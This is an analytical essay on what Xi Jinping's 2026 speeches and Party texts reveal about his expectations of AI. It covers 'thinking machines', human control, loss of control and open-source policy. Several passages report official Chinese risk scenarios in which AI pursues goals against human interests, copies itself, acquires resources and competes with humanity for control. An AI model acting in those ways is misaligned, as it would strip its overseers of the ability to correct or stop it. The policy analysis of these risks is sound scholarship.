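Xi announced the new organisation in one paragraph of his speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. The rest of the speech is the best available evidence of what he expects from AI. It was his first appearance at the World AI Conference, he spoke only about AI, and the government published the full text in Chinese and English. The English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026), is about 1,300 words long, so his omissions are more significant than those in a G20 speech.

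The occasion was still diplomatic. *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) reports that Xi spoke shortly after President Trump, in a prime-time address, had accused China of the "largest compromise of election data in history". *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) notes that Elon Musk, Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who had taken part in earlier conferences, did not come in 2026. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN secretary-general all spoke after Xi, so he was talking largely to governments that will use other countries' AI.

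### Steam, electricity and the internet

Xi opened with the 1956 Dartmouth workshop in the United States, where a group of young scholars first proposed the concept of artificial intelligence. He described the seventy years since then as a time of "twists and turns".

He then said that the steam engine opened industrial civilisation, electricity lit up modern society, and the internet connected the world. Each of these revolutions, he said, profoundly reshaped how people produce and live and brought a great leap in economic and social development. In his letters and summit speeches, he had mentioned only a "new round" of technological revolution, without saying what the earlier rounds were.

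All three are standard examples of general-purpose technologies, and the comparison is the clearest sign in the speech that Xi thinks of AI as one. It is a strong comparison, because he credits steam with starting a new civilisation. But he doesn't say that AI will be as important as the other three, or more so. In the next paragraph of the speech, he uses "unprecedented" to describe how active AI innovation has become (前所未有的活跃期), not how powerful the technology is.

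### "When machines begin to think"

Xi then listed four questions that humanity has to face. The official English translation of the first is "How to get along with thinking machines?" The Chinese is 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处. The newsletter Sinocism's translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (Xi, 2026), is closer to the Chinese: "when machines begin to think, how are humans to get along with them?"

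The official translation leaves out 开始, "begin". Chinese verbs have no tense, so Xi could mean machines that already think or machines that will one day do so. The other three questions make the first reading more likely, because they have the same form and are about things Xi treats as facts: algorithms taking part in decisions, technology challenging ethics, and a divide that "keeps widening". He probably means that machines have started to think, or are about to.

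In his letters, Xi wrote that AI was changing industries and ways of life, but never that a machine does anything a mind does. In this question, a machine is the subject of the verb "think", and 相处, "get along with", is a word people normally use about other people. Diplomatic convention required neither choice, and Xi put the question first.

On the other hand, speech-writers like a striking opening, and people have talked about thinking machines since the first computers. The line also suited the conference's theme, "Intelligent Partners, Co-Creating the Future". A few paragraphs later, Xi says that AI should become a "trusted tool" (可信工具) of humanity. He doesn't explain how this fits with the opening, where he raises the question of how to get along with AI.

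Five days later the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), asked two Chinese specialists what the question meant. One of them, Zhu Konglin, a professor of AI at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said that AI was changing from a tool that carries out instructions into a machine that makes decisions on its own. He pointed out that today's models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) write plans, give initial medical assessments and operate equipment, sometimes in ways that people can't fully predict. He also asked what people should do when machines think as well as humans, or better.

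Li Dehao, who runs a digital-industry institute in Guangdong, gave more specific reasons for concern. He said that robots give AI hands and feet, and that some businesses have begun giving agents long-term goals, such as running an operation and continually earning money. Without the right constraints, an agent might pursue its goal against human interests. He also said that AI improves exponentially while legislation advances linearly. He compared AI and the people who build and use it to a baby with immature parents.

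Li's second reason is close to what Western safety researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intended. The interview is good evidence that the Party was content for readers to understand Xi's question this way, but weaker evidence of what he meant, since the specialists were interpreting a line they had not written. Zhu also described an orderly future in which people make the final decisions, and warned against panic over an "AI threat".

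*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike system. So an engineer in Xi's audience could have understood "thinking machines" to mean very good workers.

Xi's second question was how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. The Chinese verb is 参与, "participate", which implies that people are still involved. He didn't name the decisions, which could be anything from granting a loan to launching a missile. Banks were using software to assess borrowers long before chatbots existed, so this question is weaker evidence than the first of what he expects AI to become.

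### Into the physical world

Xi then made four recommendations. In the first, on growth, he called AI a new engine of the world economy and said it is moving "from the digital world into the physical world" (正从"数字世界"走向"物理世界"). As in the 2018 letter, 正 means the change is already under way.

He was presumably thinking of robots and factories, and the exhibition gives some idea of how far the change had gone. Graylin and colleagues counted more than 200 robotics companies there. Unitree, one of the best known, made only 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoid robots in 2025 and still did about 80 percent of its assembly by hand. Graylin and colleagues thought China had a real advantage in hardware, but that software and training were holding its robots back.

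Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a more ambitious example at the conference, a platform for scientific research. According to a Xinhua report in People's Daily, a researcher can give it a goal, such as modifying a protein. Several models then propose designs, robots test them, and the platform uses the results to improve the next round of designs. Xi spoke, as he might have in a speech on industrial policy, of upgrading traditional industries, cultivating new ones and applying AI across "all sectors and businesses". He did not mention anything like the laboratory's platform.

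### Inherent and secondary risks

Xi's second recommendation was about safety. He asked countries to take the "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) of AI seriously, and to establish laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Chinese terms are more technical than the English ones. 内生 means arising from within, and 衍生 means derived from something else.

Both terms come from the vocabulary of China's regulators. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 published a second version of its AI safety framework. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes its three classes of risk: those inherent in the technology, those that come from applying it, and "derivative" ones. The derivative class covers wider effects, such as lost jobs, demand for energy and harm to education. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework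 to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds an extreme case to this class, AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. It lists unexplainable models, biased training data and leaks of personal data as inherent risks. (The two disagree about which version of the framework introduced the derivative class.)

Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, read Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks as a possible sign that he worries about flaws in model design and unpredictable behavior by AI systems. The sign is rather weak, because the regulators who use these terms count quite ordinary defects as "inherent" risks and the most alarming scenario as a "secondary" one. Xi also spoke of "various types" (各类) of risk, so he was most likely referring to the entire official list without ranking it.

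The same recommendation contains the sentence on human control, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI always remains under human control"). The wording is identical to that in the ethical norms of 2021 and the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi had only announced the Initiative in 2023, but this time he said the words in his own speech. Repeating them shows that the policy still stood and that he was willing to state it himself in front of foreign leaders. He then asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is a complaint about American export controls on chips.

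In his third recommendation, on respect for different civilisations, Xi wanted "humanity's common values" to shape the values of AI. He seems to have been thinking of what AI tells its users about history and politics, not of whether it will obey them. "Humanity's common values" (全人类共同价值) is a set phrase that he uses in many speeches on foreign policy, and the surrounding sentences are about protecting cultural diversity. The sentence could be mistaken for a statement on alignment because the Chinese word it uses for AI's values, 价值观, is the ordinary word for a person's values.

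### "Measures to forestall loss of control"

Near the end of the speech, after listing China's promises, Xi made the remark that attracted the most attention from safety researchers. In the official English version, he asked countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese, 防范失控的措施越要及时完善, uses 失控, the normal term for loss of control.

In the Chinese sentence, Xi uses the pattern 越是…越要… ("the more… the more…") to say that the faster AI advances, the more accurately countries must set its direction, the more precisely they must regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve the measures against loss of control. This link between faster progress and a greater need for protection is the closest he comes in the speech to a statement about future systems. The official translation, which begins "With AI advancing at a staggering speed", weakens the link.

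What he means by loss of control is harder to establish. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established Chinese definition of the term as applied to AI. It proposed one with two parts: either a system fails to operate according to the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Chinese documents that the glossary quotes use the word in at least three ways:

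- An agent leaves its preset course because of a badly specified goal or some other fault, with unpredictable physical results.
- Extremists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, so that governments lose control of that knowledge.
- AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control.

The last two both come from the 2025 framework, which also calls for strict prevention of loss-of-control risks that threaten "the survival and development of humanity", and then uses the same words on human control that Xi used. His speech-writers had probably seen this passage or something close to it. If so, they kept the term and the demand for human control but left out the threat to human survival.

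Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, concluded that TC260 wrote the framework chiefly as a guide for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. They noted that it proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and quoted Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, who thought it had brought existential risks into policy considerations. But they pointed out that controlling politically sensitive content had been the main purpose of China's binding AI rules, and they did not expect that to change.

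### How specialists understood the warning

Arcesati called the line Xi's first known use of the term "loss of control" specifically about AI. Xi had already used the term at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. She thought he probably meant AI systems that go wrong, and found no clear sign, in the speech or elsewhere, that China's leaders worry about alignment as the international safety community understands it.

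*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is less cautious. MIRI, an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, wrote that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control". It quoted his sentence without the parts about AI's direction and regulation. MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it had a reason to choose the stronger interpretation.

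People also left the conference with different impressions. According to Graylin and colleagues, a leading AI safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo that Xi's safety remarks "could have been written by me". But people close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He found that Chinese laboratories treated safety as complying with rules and that loss of control was mostly not among their priorities, though some safety institutes were paying more attention to it.

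Arcesati's doubt is reasonable, because Xi never says why a machine would stop obeying. But by July 2026 the official meaning of 失控 included machines competing with people for control, so there is no good reason to assume he meant only malfunctions. He was probably endorsing a general official concern without committing himself to a particular version of it. Ministries had used both 失控 and "human control" before he did, and the appearance of 失控 in his own speech suggests that the subject had moved up the leadership's agenda.

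The remark was short, and Chinese editors did not treat it as the main news. Xinhua's Chinese report, issued alongside the full text of the speech, omits the sentence containing 失控 ("loss of control") and goes directly from China's promises to Xi's closing pledge of openness. It keeps the sentence on human control.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group attached more importance to where Xi put safety in the speech. She wrote for DigiChina that Chinese leaders had previously left it to the end or covered it with a brief catch-all reference, but Xi made inherent and secondary risks, and the need for early warning, one of his main points. Her explanation is that Chinese officials considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem while those models lagged behind American ones, and thought it enough to regulate applications. That position becomes harder to maintain as Chinese models approach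 the frontier.

If Lu is right, the change is some evidence of capability, since Xi would be responding to what Chinese systems can now do. She also gave a less flattering explanation, that China wants to look good to foreigners who worry about AI, and she left open which was correct. Both motives could easily be involved. She noted that China still places only modest requirements on the developers of general models.

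Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected the laws, monitoring and emergency systems Xi called for to lead soon to stricter rules in China, with more testing of models before release and tighter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. She also found it notable that he repeated his support for open source. Training the best models is expensive, which tempts companies to sell access instead of giving models away, and powerful open models are riskier to release. She concluded that Xi was not ready to give up open source despite these concerns, because it gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology.

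As in Gyeongju, Xi's support for open source is evidence against the idea that he thinks very dangerous AI is close. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it, so "circuit breakers" would be of little use. Sheehan and Singer reported that Chinese regulators had already warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The only remedy the regulators offered was better assessment.

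Beijing's policy on open models may have been less settled than the speech suggests. Graylin and colleagues cite reports by Reuters and the Financial Times that the authorities were considering limiting exports of advanced models, although laboratory leaders at the conference said nobody had pressed them to close their models. Arcesati was unsure whether such limits would reflect worry about alignment or fear of leaking technology to rivals.

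### The essay in *Qiushi*

Arcesati also pointed to an essay in the Party's top theory journal, which she dated to the day before the speech. She did not name it, but her description fits *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans* (Wen Ping, 2026), a commentary in *Qiushi* dated 15 July and published under a pen name. Taken at face value, she wrote, the essay suggests that the Party is moving towards a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving people's own judgement and power.

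The essay begins with language models, robots and systems that combine sight, sound and reasoning. Wen then asks whether people will give up independent judgement and submit to algorithms, and whether human labour will become an appendage to data-labelling. Wen argues against the opinion that algorithms can and should dominate business, society and the design of institutions, and traces it to Western "instrumental rationalism", a habit of judging everything by efficiency. Drawing on Marx, Wen argues that machines extend human abilities and should never rule people, and that AI, however complex the model, is still "materialized labor and an extension of human intellect".

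The worst danger Wen describes is that AI will decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can't understand or question it. People would become "data nodes", and society would become a testing ground for algorithms. Wen proposes laws on data and model evaluation, ethics review from research to use, clear responsibility for companies, and public education. Wen then turns to the classics, including Confucius's saying that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning that he shouldn't have only a single use.

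In the essay, people lose control by handing it over to AI, not because AI rebels, and this could happen with systems much less capable than AGI. The word 失控 ("loss of control") doesn't appear. Wen worries that people will stop thinking for themselves, whereas Western arguments about superintelligence usually concern a system that takes power against its makers' wishes. The two dangers can overlap, because a society that defers to algorithms would find it harder to notice that one of them had gone wrong.

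Wen writes that the more powerful the technology and the more precise the algorithm, the more promptly rules must keep up, a sentence built very much like Xi's on regulation. Wen ends the essay by quoting a speech Xi had given a week earlier and asking that technology remain a tool. Xi's phrase "trusted tool" is therefore a shorter form of the same official position. His phrase "thinking machines" fits that position less well, because a theorist who calls AI materialised labour would hesitate to write that machines think.

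The conference's declaration, a chair's statement that Xinhua published the same day, went into much more detail than Xi did. The table compares the three texts.

| Subject | Xi's speech | Chair's statement | *Qiushi* essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of change | Follows steam, electricity and the internet | "Far-reaching" effect on human civilisation | Speed, breadth and depth "far exceed" any earlier technological revolution |
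| Control | AI always under human control | The same sentence | Technology stays a tool; people keep their judgement |
| Loss of control (失控) | Once | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Most advanced models | No specific measures | Leading companies should proceed prudently and install guardrails | No specific measures |
| Agents | Not mentioned | Limits on what they may decide; records of what they do | Not mentioned |
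| Jobs | Not mentioned | Assess and respond to the effect on employment | Work reduced to serving algorithms |

Wen's claim that AI far exceeds every earlier revolution is stronger than anything Xi says. A Party journal was willing to publish it that week, so Xi's calmer comparison was probably deliberate, or at least suited to an audience of foreign governments.

In the chair's statement, Chinese officials also warned that advances in frontier AI could threaten finance, electricity, telecoms and transport. So they were willing to be specific about dangerous capabilities in a text without Xi's name on it. They addressed the request for prudence to the world's "leading" AI companies, most of which are American, so that request too may have been partly diplomatic.

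Much of the conference was about agents, which Xi did not mention in his speech. In the DigiChina forum, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described sessions on whether agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers. The internet regulator also issued an initiative on the global governance of agents. Xi also left out employment, although he had raised it in his 2018 letter to the conference, when AI could do far less of people's work.

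### What China promised

Xi announced three measures for the next five years. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI seminars and training courses. It will set up centres for cooperation on AI applications with BRICS, the African Union, the Arab League, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, ASEAN (Southeast Asia) and CELAC (Latin America and the Caribbean). It will also bring MAZU, an AI weather-warning system, to 30 countries.

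The training offer is small, at 1,000 places a year. Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations, that would be seven or eight places each. The Chinese term, 专题研修培训, suggests short specialised courses, not degrees. The centres would reach more than a hundred countries, but Xi gave no budget, and "application" (应用) indicates that they will put existing AI to use. The weather system, which could save lives through storm warnings, is the most concrete promise because Xi named a product and a number of countries.

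All three measures suit AI as a general-purpose technology. They are the equivalents of the electricians, local projects and few obvious early uses that countries need when they adopt electricity. A storm-warning system has to predict the weather well, but it doesn't need to think. A five-year programme of short courses would be an odd centrepiece if Xi expected machines to do most intellectual work by 2031, though people would still have to learn how to use such machines.

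Another reason for the package is that it gave governments what they were asking for. At a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva ten days before the speech, governments gave priority to building capacity, while most of the non-governmental groups that sent in submissions ranked safety first, according to Graylin and colleagues. Xi did not offer the affordable computing power that Secretary-General Guterres had proposed as part of a global fund. Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips themselves, so providing computing power would have been expensive whatever he expects of AI.

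A safety commitment would have been better evidence that Xi took loss of control seriously. Several people at the conference told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety testing, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Xi called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", but he proposed no tests and named no date. Nothing he promised would require a Chinese company to hold back a model.

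## What Xi says about AI to Party audiences and at APEC 2026

Xi spoke about AI to a Chinese audience in Beijing on 8 July 2026, nine days before he spoke in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's English-language report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), about 4,300 officials, scientists and engineers attended the joint event, which included the national science awards and the assemblies of China's two state academies. Hubei Daily (2026) printed his full speech and part of the official summary on the same page.

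Speeches like this one help show whether Xi believes what he tells foreigners, since a phrase he also uses when instructing officials is better evidence of belief than one he uses only abroad. This check is imperfect because the Party publishes these texts knowing that foreign analysts read them, and because Xi has other aims at home, such as motivating scientists and restraining local governments.

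### Four texts for officials

The earliest text is the readout of the Politburo study session of 31 October 2018, where Gao Wen of Peking University lectured. In DigiChina's translation, Xi calls AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning it pulls other technologies along. He says that developing it faster will help China gain the initiative in global technological competition, and he wants the core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". Six weeks earlier, in his letter to the Shanghai conference, he had described AI as an opportunity for countries to seize together.

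In the same readout, Xi lists "autonomous operation" among AI's new features, though in his letters to technology fairs he never describes a machine acting by itself. The corresponding list in the July 2026 speech is "data-driven" operation, universal connection, human-machine collaboration and cross-sector integration. It omits autonomous operation, at a time when companies were beginning to hand whole tasks to AI agents. The drafters had probably borrowed a different set of phrases from 2018, about the "intelligent" economy, so the omission is weak evidence of Xi's view of agents. It does show that his descriptions of AI at home can lag behind the technology as much as his letters do.

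After ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo returned to AI and called on society to balance the technology's development with its governance, according to Kristy Loke, an independent researcher writing in DigiChina's forum on the April 2025 session.

The April 2025 session was the first on AI since 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture. In the Chinese readout published by Xinhua (2025), Xi admits that China still has weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies and tells officials to face the gap and redouble their efforts. He asks them to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, and to build an AI hardware and software system that is 自主可控, free of foreign interference. He also wants AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research.

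In the same DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan connected "paradigm shift" with the way AI companies talk about leaps in capability. She thought Chinese policymakers tacitly supported AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. She may well be right about policymakers, but in this readout "paradigm shift" refers to how scientists work. It shows that Xi expects AI to be useful in laboratories, which doesn't require AGI but is more than he usually tells foreign audiences.

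In April 2025, Xi also spoke more directly about AI's dangers than he had before. He said AI brought "unprecedented" opportunities and "unprecedented" risks and challenges, and called for laws, ethical rules and a system of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that Chinese leaders had not previously called AI's risks unprecedented, and that high-level documents rarely give safety a whole paragraph. They added that Xi named no specific risk, and concluded that he had put more emphasis on China's existing safety policy without changing its direction.

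On 30 January 2026 the Politburo studied "future industries". *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), a full translation of Xi's speech, names six fields, including quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and "embodied intelligence" (robots and other machines that use AI in the physical world). AI in general is not on the list, presumably because officials already counted it as an industry of the present. Xi asks officials to start with easier work before moving to harder work, and to stop local governments from "burning money" on fashionable projects. He sounds more concerned with avoiding waste than with winning a race to a fixed endpoint.

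More surprisingly, in the Chinese text of his fifth point he again asks for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time to deal in advance with new risks such as 技术失控 (technology going out of control). He mentions this risk alongside ethical lapses and the misuse of data, and applies it to new technologies in general.

The full speech became public only on 1 June, in *Qiushi*. Before then, outsiders had the original readout, in which Xinhua (2026) mentioned the "main directions" for future industries without naming them at that point. Officials received the longer version as study material. For example, Jishou University's Party committee put Xinhua's summary of the *Qiushi* essay on the agenda for its 12 June meeting.

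In the July speech Xi said AI was "booming", the word he had used in 2018, and that the situation "urges us on, and also presses us". He set 2035 as the date by which China should become a leading power in science and technology, which is a goal for China's standing rather than for AI's capabilities. In his last point he asked for monitoring and early warning, and said that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was becoming more apparent. The official summary of that point includes the request but omits the double-edged sword.

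### Which wording moved

The table sets these four texts beside Xi's statements to foreigners.

| Wording | To officials | To foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Far-reaching effects on economic development, social progress and a third item | Oct 2018: "the structure of international politics and economics" | Letter to Tianjin, May 2019: "global governance" |
| Safe (or secure), reliable and controllable | Oct 2018, Apr 2025 | Johannesburg, Aug 2023; Shanghai, Jul 2026 |
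| Beneficial, safe and fair | Apr 2025 | Gyeongju, Nov 2025; the new organisation's founding agreement, Jul 2026 |
| International public good | Apr 2025: AI "can be" one | Letter to Chongqing, Sep 2025: AI "should be" one |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Apr 2025, Jan 2026, 8 Jul 2026 | Shanghai, 17 Jul 2026 |
| Loss of control (失控) | Jan 2026, of new technologies in general | Shanghai, Jul 2026, of AI |
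| AI always under human control | In none of the four | Shanghai, Jul 2026 |
| Machines that "begin to think" | In none of the four | Shanghai, Jul 2026 |
| Gaining the initiative or an advantage over rivals | Oct 2018, Apr 2025, Jan 2026 | Offers to share, and complaints about monopoly |
| Self-reliance in chips and basic software | Apr 2025; integrated circuits a priority in Jul 2026 | Complaints about barriers |

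The request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response passes the test best. Xi made it to officials three times before he made it to foreign leaders in Shanghai, so he didn't invent it to please the foreign leaders. According to Wagner and Zhou, the government's 2021 ethics norms and the February 2025 revision of its national emergency plan contain similar mechanisms, which suggests that the idea came from Chinese administrators. The request is good evidence that Xi thinks AI can cause emergencies, but poor evidence of which ones he expects, since a government would want the same system for large-scale fraud or a failing power grid.

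The phrase "beneficial, safe and fair" was also used in China first. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) used it in English six months before it appeared in the translation of Xi's speech in Gyeongju. The three adjectives are too general to reveal much about what he thinks AI can do.

The phrase "international public good" is a case where the test can mislead. Xi used it before the Politburo in April 2025 and in a letter to a trade fair in Chongqing that September. But in the Politburo readout it appears in the final paragraph, which is about helping the Global South and coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards with other countries. That paragraph is an instruction to officials about what to say abroad, and the Chongqing letter repeats all of it except the Global South. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought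 Xi had borrowed the phrase from international statements such as one that a group of AI scientists issued in Venice in 2024. But Xi had used similar words about vaccines in 2020, so he may not have taken it from such statements.

In October 2018, Xi said at home that AI was altering the structure of international politics and economics, meaning which countries are strong. In May 2019, he used nearly the same sentence for the guests in Tianjin but replaced that item with "global governance". This change is small, but it may be the most telling. The claim about power had not come from diplomatic habit, and somebody removed it for diplomatic reasons.

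Xi demanded "human control" in front of foreign leaders but not in any of these four texts. The demand is not meant only for foreign audiences, since the sentence first appeared in norms for Chinese developers. At home, though, Xi seems content with the older and vaguer "controllable". CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*, on a November 2025 session about the internet, concluded that he appears to see AI more as an enabler of the Party's control over online discourse than as a threat to it. For that purpose, the concern is who controls AI rather than whether it can be controlled at all.

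The question about thinking machines has no counterpart in the domestic speeches, so by this test it is probably rhetoric suited to the occasion. The Party didn't hide it from Chinese readers, though. CCTV's *天天学习丨中南海月刊（2026.07）* (2026), the state broadcaster's monthly review of Xi's activities, printed all four Shanghai questions a few paragraphs after its account of the Beijing speech. In a feature on the conference for a domestic newspaper, Xinhua (2026) compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, a more positive image than the "runaway wild horse" that China's ambassador had described to the Security Council three years before.

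But printing the question did not amount to telling officials to act on it. On 30 July, two weeks after Shanghai, the Politburo met to plan economic work for the rest of the year. People's Daily reported three instructions on AI from the meeting: carry out "AI+", develop new forms of the intelligent economy, and improve the system of AI governance.

### What stays at home

Xi talks about competition far more openly with officials than with foreign audiences. On 14 July 2026, a state media report on China's AI industry was still quoting his 2018 sentence about gaining the initiative in global technological competition. Three days later, he spoke to foreign guests in Shanghai about shared benefits. The two messages are compatible, since a country can want both to lead in a technology and to supply it to others, but someone who read only his speeches to foreign audiences would miss the aim to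 lead.

He also reserves his instructions on self-reliance for Chinese audiences. On 9 February 2026, he began his first provincial inspection of the year at a Beijing industrial park for home-grown computing, where he looked at AI and robots. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), reporting for Xinhua, quote him as saying there that self-reliance in science and technology is the key to building a strong modern country. In the July speech, he named integrated circuits, alongside AI, quantum technology and the life sciences, among the fields for national projects. Abroad, he responds to China's dependence on foreign chips by complaining about other countries' barriers, and he does not tell foreign leaders that China is behind.

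Xi spoke most openly about diplomacy in the July speech, when he asked his audience to publicise China's positions and solutions widely, and to raise its influence and 话语权 ("discourse power") in the making of international rules. The summary in Hubei Daily includes the request to publicise China's positions but omits the one about influence and discourse power. Nine days later, in Shanghai, Xi presented China's positions and announced an organisation for AI cooperation. Officials had therefore been told to treat such occasions partly as a contest over who writes the rules. That doesn't make his safety proposals insincere, as governments often want influence for things they believe in.

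Specialists disagreed about what kind of contest Xi had in mind. Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's forum, thought China's leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and increasingly believed that the United States was racing towards AGI to gain a decisive advantage. He described their attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". Loke, working from the same readout, thought China believed it could win by getting AI into use across the economy. She pointed out that after ChatGPT the government had worked on market reform and access to data and computing power, rather than putting key resources behind a few chosen AGI companies.

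The readout partly supports both Triolo and Loke. Xi asks for breakthroughs in theory and methods to win an advantage, which fits Triolo's reading, and for a strong orientation towards applications, which fits Loke's. His demand for chips doesn't favour either reading, because a country also needs a great many chips to run ordinary AI in every factory and hospital. The domestic texts show that he thinks AI matters a great deal to national power, which he only hints at in his speeches abroad. They don't show whether he thinks this because he expects AGI or because he expects a very good general-purpose technology. He doesn't mention AGI in any of the four.

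### APEC in Shenzhen, November 2026

Four months after Shanghai, Xi hosted APEC. He spoke to business leaders on 18 November and to the heads of the member economies on 19 November, and mentioned AI twice in each speech.

Xi told the business audience that "large AI models" had emerged in large numbers among APEC's members, along with unicorns (private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars), and called for more cooperation in the digital economy and AI. Large models are the technology behind chatbots. Helen Toner had noticed that they were missing from the April 2025 readout, and they are also missing from the January and July texts. In Shenzhen, Xi presented them as a commercial success and did not describe what they can do.

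He then described China as a "super-sized innovation testing ground". The official English gives "factory and farm robots" as examples, but in the Chinese text issued by Xinhua, robots "go into the factory to earn a wage" (进场打工) and robot dogs "go down to the countryside to farm" (下乡务农). This is one of the few places where Xi describes machines taking up people's work instead of helping with it. However, the quotation marks around both phrases in the Chinese show that he was being playful, and he was advertising China to investors, so the passage is a poor basis for a forecast.

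At the leaders' meeting, Xi called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth". He asked for better digital infrastructure, secure cross-border data flows, an open ecosystem for innovation and the broad application of AI. These requests are general enough to fit a speech about internet infrastructure. He raised employment and vocational training separately and didn't connect them with AI, although APEC's leaders had done so in their declaration the year before.

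Neither speech mentions any risk from AI. Neither full text contains the Chinese words for risk (风险) or loss of control (失控), or any demand for human control. Xi's references to security near AI were about data, and his references to governance were about data and corruption. He said nothing about the World AI Cooperation Organization, although China's legislature had ratified its founding agreement less than two weeks earlier.

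Xi did back new institutions in other fields. He told the business leaders that China supported a world association for cooperation among bay areas, the economic regions around large harbours such as Shenzhen's. According to the Chinese text from Xinhua, he offered the heads of the member economies a research centre in Shenzhen, 20 million US dollars for APEC projects, and new cooperation bodies for digital technology, data flows, clean energy and small businesses, but none for AI.

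Xi most likely left out the AI organisation because of its membership. Some APEC members had signed the agreement while Washington was preparing to warn its partners against it, so a host who wanted everyone to back a joint declaration had good reason to avoid the subject. Xi had promoted the organisation to the same group in Gyeongju a year earlier, when nobody had joined it and Washington had not yet asked countries to choose. The change therefore probably has more to do with China's duties as host and its quarrel with Washington than with any limit on discussing AI governance at APEC.

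Xi did not warn about AI's dangers in Shenzhen in November 2026, but it is very unlikely that he had stopped worrying about them. In January and July 2026 he had told officials to prepare for technological emergencies, and in Shanghai he had asked governments to prevent loss of control. His silence in Shenzhen therefore reflects the purpose of a trade summit, and his similar silences in Rome, Bali and Gyeongju should count for little as evidence that he thought AI harmless or unimportant.

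The setting may also explain part of Xi's warnings in Shanghai, since an AI conference with safety researchers in the audience encourages remarks about control and a trade summit discourages them. His domestic texts provide uneven support for the warnings. He had already called for monitoring and emergency response three times when addressing officials. The support for "loss of control" is weaker, consisting of a single phrase about technology in general, and the texts contain nothing in his own words about thinking machines.

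The evidence is four texts for officials, spread over nearly eight years, and two APEC speeches that Xi's staff prepared for the same week. The two speeches are close to a single observation, and they are not enough to separate the effect of the audience from a change of priorities in Beijing between July and November. However, the Politburo's instructions of 30 July, which cover both "AI+" and governance, give no sign of such a change.

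## What level of AI capability the statements imply

In his published letters, speeches and study-session readouts on AI, Xi never uses the terms AGI or superintelligence. He also never gives a year by which AI will have a particular capability. Any estimate of what he expects therefore depends on indirect evidence, and the texts are consistent with at least three different beliefs.

Xi may expect AI to be a general-purpose technology that spreads through factories, hospitals, offices and the army over decades and raises output a great deal, while people continue to do most of the intellectual work.

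Xi may expect AGI or something more capable within his planning horizon. The year 2035 is a natural cut-off because it is the last milestone in the government's "AI+" plan and the date by which he wants China to be a leading power in science and technology. If he expects AGI only in the 2050s, that belief would hardly affect what he does now, so his view belongs under the general-purpose hypothesis.

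Xi may instead have no settled view on AI. Leaders often approve policies on subjects where they haven't made up their minds. If that is true of Xi, his advisers disagree about AI, his drafters choose wording that suits several outcomes, and he sees no need to decide which one to expect.

### How much one phrase can show

A phrase is evidence for one of these hypotheses only if Xi would be more likely to use it under that hypothesis than under the others. The calculation below shows how much this matters, using illustrative probabilities that readers can replace with their own.

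Suppose a reader starts with a 20 percent probability that Xi expects AGI, which is odds of 1 to 4. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked how people should get along with machines that begin to think. If he had a 50 percent chance of asking this if he expects AGI and a 25 percent chance if he doesn't, the question doubles the odds to 2 to 4, which raises the probability to 33 percent.

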